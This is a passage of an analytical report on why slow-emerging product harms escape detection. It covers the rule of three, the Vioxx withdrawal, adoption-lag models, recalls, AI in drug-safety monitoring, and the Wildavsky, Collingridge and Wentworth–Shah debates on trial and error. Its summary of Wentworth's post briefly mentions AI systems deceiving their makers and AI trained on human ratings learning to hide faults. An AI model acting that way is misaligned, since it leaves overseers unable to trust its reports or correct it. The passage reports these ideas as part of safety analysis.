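By the rule of three, if a study of n people finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95% confidence. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applies the rule to a study of 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. Even if none of them had developed liver trouble, the true rate could still have been 2.4 in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 people with no injuries can't rule out a rate of one injury per 1,000 users, which would mean 80,000 injuries if 80 million people later used the product.

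*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of those 3,000 people had heart disease, the product could still injure up to 3% of heart patients. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the design of the trials of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) largely excluded people with heart disease, although 68.8% of older arthritis patients in Western Australia in 2000 also had prescriptions for cardiovascular medicines.

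The rule of three assumes that researchers would recognise a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for it, and for how long. A six-month trial cannot detect an injury that takes ten years to appear. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* describes reports of cancer in people taking arthritis drugs, in which the median delay for the older type of drug ranged from 3.6 to 7.1 years, depending on the drug.

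Common illnesses are harder to detect than the rule suggests, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. For a fairly rare event, a trial with an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference needs roughly

*n* = 16*p̄*/Δ²

people in each group, where *p̄* is the average of the two groups' risks and Δ is the difference between them. According to *Tips from Other Journals*, the comparison groups in the Vioxx trials had a median of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. To detect a doubling of that rate within a year, a trial would need about 16,600 people in each group. If the product instead caused the same number of extra injuries of a kind nobody had ever seen, about 2,100 users would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one case. A 20% rise in heart attacks would take about 300,000 people in each group, far more than companies recruit.

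Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

### How far use can grow before the first signal

A simple model shows why the speed of adoption matters. It is arithmetic on round numbers, not a finding from the literature. Suppose the number of users doubles every *d* years and the harm takes *L* years to show. The clock starts when the product has enough users for their injuries to stand out once they appear. By the time they do, use has grown by a factor of

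2^(*L*/*d*)

If a product's injuries appear five years after a person starts using it, and use doubles every five years, use grows by a factor of 2 during that lag. If use doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 32, so about 97% of users have had the product for less than five years and none of their injuries have appeared yet.

Growth slows as a product runs out of new customers. If *K* is the largest possible number of users and *N*₀ the number at the start, a standard S-shaped curve gives

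*N* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) · 2^(−*L*/*d*))

The table starts from 10 million users, with a lag of five years and a limit of one billion.

| Doubling time | Growth factor without a limit | Users at the first signal, without a limit | Users at the first signal, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2.5 years | 4 | 40 million | 39 million |
| 1 year | 32 | 320 million | 244 million |
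| 6 months | 1,024 | 10.2 billion | 912 million |

When a product spreads very fast, the only limit on exposure is the number of people who will ever want it, because nearly all of them have it before the first injury appears. This limit hardly matters for products that spread slowly.

The model can also be turned towards Bostrom's threshold. Suppose investigators need *m* cases before they recognise a harm, and even new users have already had a harmful dose. The clock then starts at *m*/*p* users, and the number of people who will eventually be victims is

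*p* · (*m*/*p*) · 2^(*L*/*d*) = *m* · 2^(*L*/*d*)

The rate *p* cancels out, because a rarer harm injures a smaller share of users, but more people have to use the product before anyone notices. If recognition takes 1,000 cases and the harm takes five years to appear, there will be 32,000 victims if use doubles every year. To reach 1.245 billion deaths, use would have to double about twenty times before the harm appeared, for instance every year for twenty years. The product would also have to kill at least 15% of its users, even if everyone on Earth used it.

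Exposure often continues after sales stop. If the remaining units stay in use for *s* years on average, the ratio of exposure after the ban to exposure before it is about

0.69 · *s*/*d*

provided that use was still doubling until the ban. For a coating that stays on walls for ten years and whose use doubled every year, nearly seven times as much exposure comes after the ban as before it. For a pill that patients finish within a month, the ratio is about 6%. Fast adoption makes the ratio worse, because most units are nearly new on the day that sales stop.

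### Vioxx

The American company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, mainly for arthritis. Merck designed it to avoid the stomach damage that older painkillers can cause. More than 80 million people took it.

An early sign of harm from Vioxx came in June 2000, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of a trial called VIGOR. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients, and Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut injuries. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, which works out to about 20 people and four people respectively.

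VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Its investigators suggested that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The naproxen group had only four heart attacks, so the true ratio was uncertain and the dispute continued.

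The FDA reviewed Vioxx's possible heart risk in February 2001 but required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes followed in April 2002. Meanwhile, Merck advertised the drug directly to the public. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, argued that a two-year moratorium on such advertising for new drugs could prevent a similar tragedy. In terms of the model, a moratorium lengthens the doubling time while the evidence comes in. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), Merck's Michael Heinley denied that the company had acted improperly and said that for many patients no other medicine had worked.

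The dispute ended with APPROVe, a trial that compared Vioxx with placebo to see whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. The trial had 2,587 patients (*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, 2008). Its safety board recommended stopping it because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 (Nissen, *ADAPT*, 2006). In the final count, 59 patients on Vioxx and 34 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a related event.

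The lag-and-doubling model fits Vioxx only if *L* includes the time people spend arguing about the cause. *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a pooled analysis that found more heart attacks in short trials too, although early accounts of APPROVe said that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Most of the five years therefore went on attributing the harm to the drug and deciding to stop, rather than on waiting for the harm to appear. If new patients had started Vioxx at an even rate, about 64 million of the 80 million would have started after the FDA received the VIGOR results, and 36 million after the label warning.

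Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether British medical records could have revealed the cardiovascular risk of Vioxx sooner. They identified 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One analysis compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months. It showed an 83% higher risk overall, and a clear signal within two years of the British launch. Another analysis, which compared the patients with similar people who had had no such event, took three years to produce a signal.

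By May 2001, two years after the launch, the FDA had already had the VIGOR results for eleven months. The records would therefore have helped mainly to establish whether the drug was the cause, since neither comparison depended on naproxen. Even this is somewhat optimistic, because Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use of a drug inflates the result of the self-comparison, and use was bound to rise in the first two years. They also knew which drug and which illness to examine. A monitoring system has to search many pairs of drugs and illnesses, and testing 10,000 harmless pairs at the usual 5% level will raise about 500 false alarms.

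Estimates of the damage vary widely. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users and get 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. This is probably too high, because the trial's patients were due to take Vioxx for three years and many users outside the trial took it only briefly. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a figure of about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths for the United States alone. Even if all 1.3 million events had been fatal, the death toll would be about a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold.

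Withdrawal worked well because one company made the drug, pharmacies could stop dispensing it, and patients had at most a few months' supply at home. Most could also switch to another painkiller. Withdrawal could not restore heart muscle that had already died, and the risk may have outlasted the treatment. Ross, Madigan and colleagues report in *Does Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Persist After Discontinuation?* that the risk stayed higher during the year after patients stopped. In the trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, the increase in that year was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a lasting risk.

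### What people can and cannot recall

Vioxx was easier to recall than most physical products. Artifacts fall into four broad classes, depending on what it takes to get them back.

| Class | How people can stop the harm | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software with central updates | The maker changes or disables connected copies within hours | Offline copies, machines that no longer start, lost data |
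| Physical products | Somebody finds each unit and repairs or removes it | Units with unknown owners, or built into other things |
| Dispersed substances | Producers stop releasing more | Nearly everything already released, until it breaks down |
| Published designs | The publisher issues a warning; authorities restrict parts or builders | Copies on other people's computers, and whatever they build from them |

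Central updates make *s* very short, but only if the harm hasn't disabled the update channel. They also don't help a user who has already lost money or acted on bad medical advice.

The hard part of recalling a physical product is finding the units. The Japanese company Takata made airbags with a propellant that deteriorates over years of heat and humidity. It can then explode too violently and spray metal fragments at the driver. Carmakers recalled about 67 million of these airbags in the United States alone. They knew who had bought each car new, and dealers replaced the parts for free. Yet in 2018, ten years after the first recall, millions of American cars still had them. Ordinary goods such as bookcases and paint have no register of owners, so recalled units are even harder to find.

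For dispersed substances, chemistry determines how long exposure lasts, as the ozone layer's slow recovery under the Montreal Protocol shows. A product can also move from one class to another. A recycling firm can collect a refrigerator as a physical product, but if somebody crushes it first, the gas inside escapes and becomes a dispersed substance.

Published designs are the only class in which the number of units can keep growing after the maker has withdrawn the product. In May 2013, the US State Department ordered the group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed available elsewhere. This is a hard case because the pistol was meant to be dangerous. If a design has a hidden fault, a prominent warning may stop people from building it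 when a takedown can't. However, a warning about Wentworth's fusion generator would reveal to would-be bombers exactly what they had overlooked.

### Whether AI speeds up detection

If AI helps people invent products faster, it might also help them find the dangers faster. Most of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where regulators hold millions of reports of suspected side effects. The standard statistical method is to look for drugs and illnesses that are reported together unusually often.

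Duru, Ezeja and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, reviewed 12 studies that compared this standard method with machine learning. Machine learning did better in nine. In the most striking comparison, machine learning found four of five side effects in the first year, while the standard method found none. Across the studies, the standard method caught between 18% and 75% of known side effects, and machine learning caught between 43% and 100%.

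These results are encouraging, but they come from a conference abstract and cover only five side effects. Studies of this kind also score a method against harms that experts have already confirmed, which favours harms similar to those in the training data. Duru and colleagues say that machine learning excelled at rare events, whereas *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape*, a 2026 review, lists poor detection of rare reactions among the main problems and calls for more testing in real clinics.

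AI has done less for attribution. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), all FDA staff, conclude in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* that software can increasingly handle routine work on reports, such as spotting duplicates and missing details. Judging whether the drug caused the illness still depends on experts, partly because nobody has written down their reasoning as steps a computer could follow. Wu and colleagues also warn that a language model's summary can leave out a crucial detail.

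In a pilot study, Wu and colleagues asked two models to pick out safety information from reports. A small model trained for the task scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Llama-4, a general language model without such training, scored 0.42. They present this as an illustration, not a conclusive test, and newer general models may well do better. The British Vioxx study used ordinary statistics, and its advantage came from linked medical records. Most products outside medicine don't have such records; for example, no database tracks which families own a certain sofa and which later fall ill.

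Predicting toxicity before anyone uses a product would be more valuable, because nobody would have to be harmed first. Researchers have built models that forecast a drug's side effects before it goes on sale, and some score highly, but few have had enough independent testing for companies to rely on them. CIOMS expects prediction to move towards these early stages of drug development but warns about hype. Such models learn from harms already recorded. Even a perfect predictor of human toxicity would have passed CFC-12, which was safe to breathe but damaged the ozone layer.

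Faster detection can also shorten only part of the lag. Suppose an injury takes four years to develop and doctors need another year to recognise it. If use of the product doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in those five years. If AI cuts the time doctors need from a year to a month, use grows about 17-fold before the first warning. But if better tools and marketing also shorten the doubling time from twelve months to nine, use grows about 44-fold, and more people will have used the product by the first warning than if AI had changed nothing.

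## Whether trial and error can keep up with powerful design tools

People have made most technologies safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. A powerful design tool lets them try many more new designs. That could help them learn faster, or it could lead to mistakes faster than anyone can correct them.

### The case for small failures

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means preventing harm, usually through central rules. Resilience means letting people try things, then recovering and learning from any harm that follows. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because a society that refuses to risk errors will never discover the benefits of trying new things.

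Short (1990) sets out the claims behind this view in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, including that nobody can be certain what a new technology will do and that safety and danger come from the same things. For example, chlorine in tap water forms traces of chloroform, a weak carcinogen. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, put this risk at about 0.01 deaths per 100,000 people. But chlorine also disinfects the water, and partly for that reason typhoid now kills almost no Americans, down from 26.7 per 100,000 a year in 1900–1904.

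Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A town with twenty bakeries still has bread when one tries a bad recipe and closes.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that to prevent a harm, people must know what it will be, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. Resilience instead needs general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, which help with problems nobody expected.

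Trial and error works well for the tall bookcase. A few fall over, people notice, and the next version comes with a wall bracket. But Wildavsky also wrote that people must sample the unknown "in small doses", and a free design that ten million people build in a month is a large dose. He also accepted that backups protect a system only if they fail independently, which Short calls a critical caveat. If all twenty bakeries got their recipe from the same design tool, they could all fail on the same morning and leave the town without bread.

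Wildavsky allowed exceptions to trial and error. He preferred anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. This leaves him without a good answer to a hidden hazard of catastrophic size, because nobody can predict it well enough for anticipation to work, and the harm would be too great for society to learn by letting it happen.

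After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that the accident refuted his views, since mistakes are part of life. That is fair, because one accident is weak evidence about long-run safety. Short has a better objection to Wildavsky's inference that, because society has grown safer, the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. He replies that scientists discovered many of the "new" hazards through careful monitoring, and that governments' monitoring of public health helped people live longer. He also doubts that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. The history of leaded petrol supports Short on both points.

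### How risky technologies avoided disaster

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988, first published in 1986), Morone and Woodhouse asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They expected trial and error to work badly for such risks. A mistake could affect the whole planet or be impossible to undo, and evidence could take decades to emerge, as it did for DDT. There were also more than 60,000 commercial chemicals to watch.

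Trial and error worked surprisingly well for pesticides. Soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Early entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and orchard owners quickly did so.

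Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators of more dangerous technologies had done more than wait for mistakes. They guarded against the worst outcomes, erred on the side of caution, tested for dangers in advance, learned from experience and set priorities among the risks. Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to combining all five strategies. In the mid-1970s, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Scientists then simulated some of the worst cases in the laboratory. When the results were reassuring, officials relaxed the rules step by step.

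Containment let these biologists make mistakes without spreading them. The maker of a design tool could follow the same sequence by first refusing requests for, say, new long-lived gases, then testing a sample of designs under controlled conditions, and widening access as the results came in. But once a design is public, its users may build it anywhere.

The book's evidence is limited. It covers five technologies, and even if each had a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none did. Morone and Woodhouse credit part of the good record to luck and to consequences that had not yet appeared. They looked only at the United States, and Lowrance, in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, responded to their question by citing the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Morone and Woodhouse also misjudged the ozone problem twice. They called international cooperation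 improbable shortly before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and they thought the damage might be somewhat smaller than scientists had first expected, just as news of the Antarctic ozone hole was spreading.

### Easy to change or easy to understand

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the main obstacle to correcting technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology early on, but by the time they know enough about its harmful effects to avoid them, factories, jobs and habits depend on it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

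Leaded petrol is a good example of this. The American government could have stopped it cheaply in 1925, but by the 1970s refineries and carmakers around the world relied on it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and concludes that it is real but often manageable. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine burns fuel and gives off gases that chemists already understand. They have also done well with airliners and nuclear reactors, where a limited number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. Even Chernobyl, the worst civilian nuclear accident, is projected to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

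Hazards have been hardest to control when scientists discover a new way of causing harm, when the danger depends on how people respond to an innovation, or when a technology is broad and poorly defined. A general design tool is broad, but any harm from most of its products would be of a familiar kind that toxicologists and engineers can check for. Their checks would have been less help with CFCs, because scientists did not know when CFCs were introduced that they could damage the ozone layer.

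Regulation usually starts late and then catches up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as success only if nature can tolerate the delay without sudden collapses or irreversible damage.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that stay easy to correct, such as those that people can build quickly and in small units. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reviews his work and its connection with incrementalism, the practice of changing things in small steps. Design tools make one part of correction easier. If a coating turns out to be toxic, a tool may suggest a replacement in an afternoon. But the tool doesn't make it cheaper to strip the old coating from ten million walls, or weaken the companies that sell that coating.

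### When the design loop breaks

John Wentworth, who wrote the fusion generator story, examined how trial and error can fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this also works for making AI safe, people will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should study how it can fail. He mentions a sudden jump in AI abilities and AI systems that deceive their makers, but most of the post covers simpler failures that also apply to designs.

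People may hide problems instead of solving them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. If 100 faults produce messages, and the programmers fix 40 and silence the other 60, the executive sees no errors but customers still have 60 faults. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. A rater would mark down an ugly bookcase, but could easily approve one whose varnish takes ten years to harm anybody.

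People may also not know what to look for. A medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder for the first time sees only a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser tells him that the powder will explode and another that the ritual lets people see distant places, he can't judge who is right. He could throw a pinch of the powder on a fire, though Wentworth points out that home-made explosives are risky to test. Small tests work for hazards that appear quickly and at small scale. They would have revealed little about leaded petrol, Wentworth's example of a problem that appears only after decades of large-scale use.

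Another difficulty is that people improve what they can measure. Wentworth quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's point that a campaigner can use trial and error to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should. Similarly, a company can measure a product's sales every week but may need thirty years to measure its effect on buyers' health.

Some readers disputed Wentworth's sharp division between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. One argued that it works to varying degrees, so better feedback could turn a failure into a success. Wentworth answered that ordinary business already provides plenty of attempts, because customers complain and companies fix things, and that a few more would rarely change the outcome. His answer is weaker for slow harms, because customers can't complain about an injury they don't yet have. Research that revealed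 such injuries earlier would add attempts that the market doesn't provide.

Another reader wrote that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, because people may have only a limited number of attempts before it happens. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails is 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten.

According to one comment, companies and governments that hide too many problems lose customers or voters and eventually collapse, and their members move to healthier organisations. This process is close to Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, but it protects everyone else only if an organisation collapses before its product has done most of its harm.

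### Rolling the dice

Two years earlier, Wentworth and Rohin Shah had argued about how often users make mistakes, in the comments under *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Shah thought it obvious that no tool is completely safe, and asked for a reason to think the risk was high. Wentworth answered with a story about a bomber that had identical levers for its flaps and landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake until engineers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever.

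Wentworth concluded that people will make any mistake that a design makes easy. He compared each use of such a design to a die roll, and expected one to turn out badly eventually.

Shah thought this claim was too strong. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for at least a few centuries, and thought they could keep falling towards zero as people came to understand accidents better. He hoped people would roll the dice less and less often, so that the total number of rolls stayed bounded. He accepted that AI would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought people could rely partly on themselves until well after advanced AI arrived.

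The dispute comes down to a sum. If use number *n* has a chance *p*ₙ of causing a disaster, the chance that the first *N* uses cause none is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) ≈ e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)), with *n* = *N*

If the risk starts at *p* and falls by a fraction *δ* each time, the sum of the risks never exceeds *p*/*δ*. The table gives the chance of no disaster for a starting risk of 1%.

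| How the risk changes | After 100 uses | After 10,000 uses | After 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | almost none | almost none |
| Falls by a hundredth each time | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Is 1% divided by the number of the use | 95% | 91% | 87% |

If every use carries the same risk, Wentworth is right that disaster is only a matter of time. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each use, Shah is right, and the chance of never having a disaster is about 90%. But a falling risk is not enough by itself. If it falls by only a hundredth with each use, the risks still add up to a finite total, but a disaster is more likely than not. If the risk on the nth use is 1%/n, the total grows without limit, so disaster is certain in theory, but it may take longer than anyone cares about.

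Another comment in the thread replaces the two levers with a large panel of switches and dials. A combination that usually extends the flaps also retracts the wheels when some unrelated switch is in the wrong position. Forty two-way switches have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and checking them all at a thousand a second would take 35 years. Testers would soon find the common faults but miss many rare ones, so the risk might fall quickly and then level off. If it levelled off at one in 10,000 per use, the next 10,000 uses would carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

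### What the accident record supports

Commercial aviation fits Shah's pattern best. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that the risk of death had fallen from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, or by about 7% a year. Boardings grew by 5–6% a year from 1970 to 2019, so expected deaths fell by roughly 2% a year. If both trends continued forever, total deaths would stay finite.

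On American roads, use has grown faster than safety has improved. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023, a decline of nearly 3% a year. But driving grew by about 4% a year, so annual deaths rose from about 13,000 to 41,000. Wildavsky and Wildavsky report that the American death rate from all kinds of accident combined has halved since 1900.

The record is therefore evidence that the risk per use does not stay constant. It is weaker evidence that the total risk is bounded, which requires the risk per use to fall faster than use grows. A successful free design can double its users every few months, and no accident rate has fallen that fast for long.

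Aviation also has advantages that design tools lack. Investigators recover the wreckage, a few manufacturers build most of the aircraft, and regulators can tell every airline what to change. The technology changes slowly, so old lessons still apply. But when Boeing added unfamiliar flight-control software to the 737 MAX, two nearly new aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

A design tool may keep producing new kinds of product, so that people have to start learning from scratch each time. Suppose every new kind starts with a 1% risk of disaster that falls by a tenth with each use. One kind has a 90% chance of never causing a disaster, but ten kinds together have only a 37% chance, the same as a hundred uses at a constant 1%. On this model, Shah is right about any single technology, but Wentworth is right if new ones keep arriving indefinitely.

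Shah could reply that lessons carry over from one technology to the next. If each new kind of technology started with half the risk of the one before, the chance of no disaster would stay above 80% no matter how many kinds people invented. General methods such as staged releases and independent tests do carry over, but knowledge of particular dangers often does not. For example, what doctors had learned about asbestos by 1970 did not help anyone work out what CFCs would do to ozone.

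### Harms that allow no second trial

Shah's calculation assumes that people learn something from every use. If a hazard shows no sign until it causes a catastrophe, people learn nothing from the harmless uses, and the risk should be modeled as constant until then. Airlines became safer partly by studying crashes, but a harm as large as Bostrom's threshold is too great to accept for the sake of learning from it. People have to reduce the risk of such harms by learning from tests, near misses and smaller accidents.

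How well trial and error works depends on how many small accidents happen before a catastrophe. Suppose a hazard causes, on average, ten small accidents for every catastrophe. The chance that the first accident is small is then 10/11. If people need three small accidents before they act, the chance that all three come before the catastrophe is (10/11)³, or 75%. With a hundred small accidents per catastrophe, that chance rises to 97%.

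When a product hurts people one unit at a time, the injuries usually provide plenty of warning if they appear soon enough. With CFCs and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, scientists could not wait for small accidents and had to work from theory. Wildavsky thought people could seldom rely on this kind of anticipation. It worked in both cases because someone had thought of a specific mechanism and could check it.

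### Invention at ten times the speed

Trial and error also takes time, and some researchers think AI will leave people much less of it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could speed up research enough to bring a century of technological progress within a decade or less. People would face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and their institutions would not speed up to match. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's article and the Montreal Protocol, and at ten times the pace diplomats would have had about sixteen months.

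Faster invention would not speed up everything else. CFCs would still take years to reach the upper stratosphere, so the damage would not arrive ten times sooner. New products would still need factories and buyers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags behind invention applies here. But cancers from asbestos would still take decades to appear, so after ten years of very fast invention, people could be living with a century's worth of new products whose slow effects nobody had yet seen.

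The earlier lag-and-doubling model followed a single product, but faster invention also raises the number of hazards that people have to deal with at once. If companies release *λ* products with a hidden hazard each year, and people take an average of *W* years to correct each one, the number still uncorrected settles at

*U* = *λW*

If companies invent one hazardous product a year and each hazard takes thirty years to correct, there are 30 uncorrected hazards at any time. If they invent ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the number eventually rises to 300.

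The natural reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that AI will also speed up testing and defence. Suppose an illness takes ten of the thirty years to develop, which AI can't shorten, and AI cuts the other twenty years to two. Then *W* is 12 and there are 120 uncorrected hazards, four times as many as before. If AI also catches nine out of ten hazards before the products go on sale, the number falls to 12, below the original 30. These figures are invented, but they suggest that checks before release would help more than faster correction afterwards.

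Accidental hazards are in one way easier to test for than deliberate attacks, because a toxic coating, unlike a terrorist, does not adapt to escape a test. Advances that help a tool design molecules should also help it predict whether they are toxic in known ways, so testing could keep pace with design.

Safety checks may not keep up with new designs, for two reasons. If companies use similar models to design products and to check them, the checks may miss the same hazards that the design process missed. Companies may also spend the time that AI saves on more inventions rather than on checks, because customers pay for the product, while the benefit of a thorough check often goes to people who never bought it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI, because some decisions will come before AI can help with them.

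The formula counts all hazards equally, regardless of severity. A shorter *W* means fewer injuries from a hazard that people can correct, but it makes no difference for one that allows no second trial. Safety then depends entirely on whether somebody finds the hazard before the first use.
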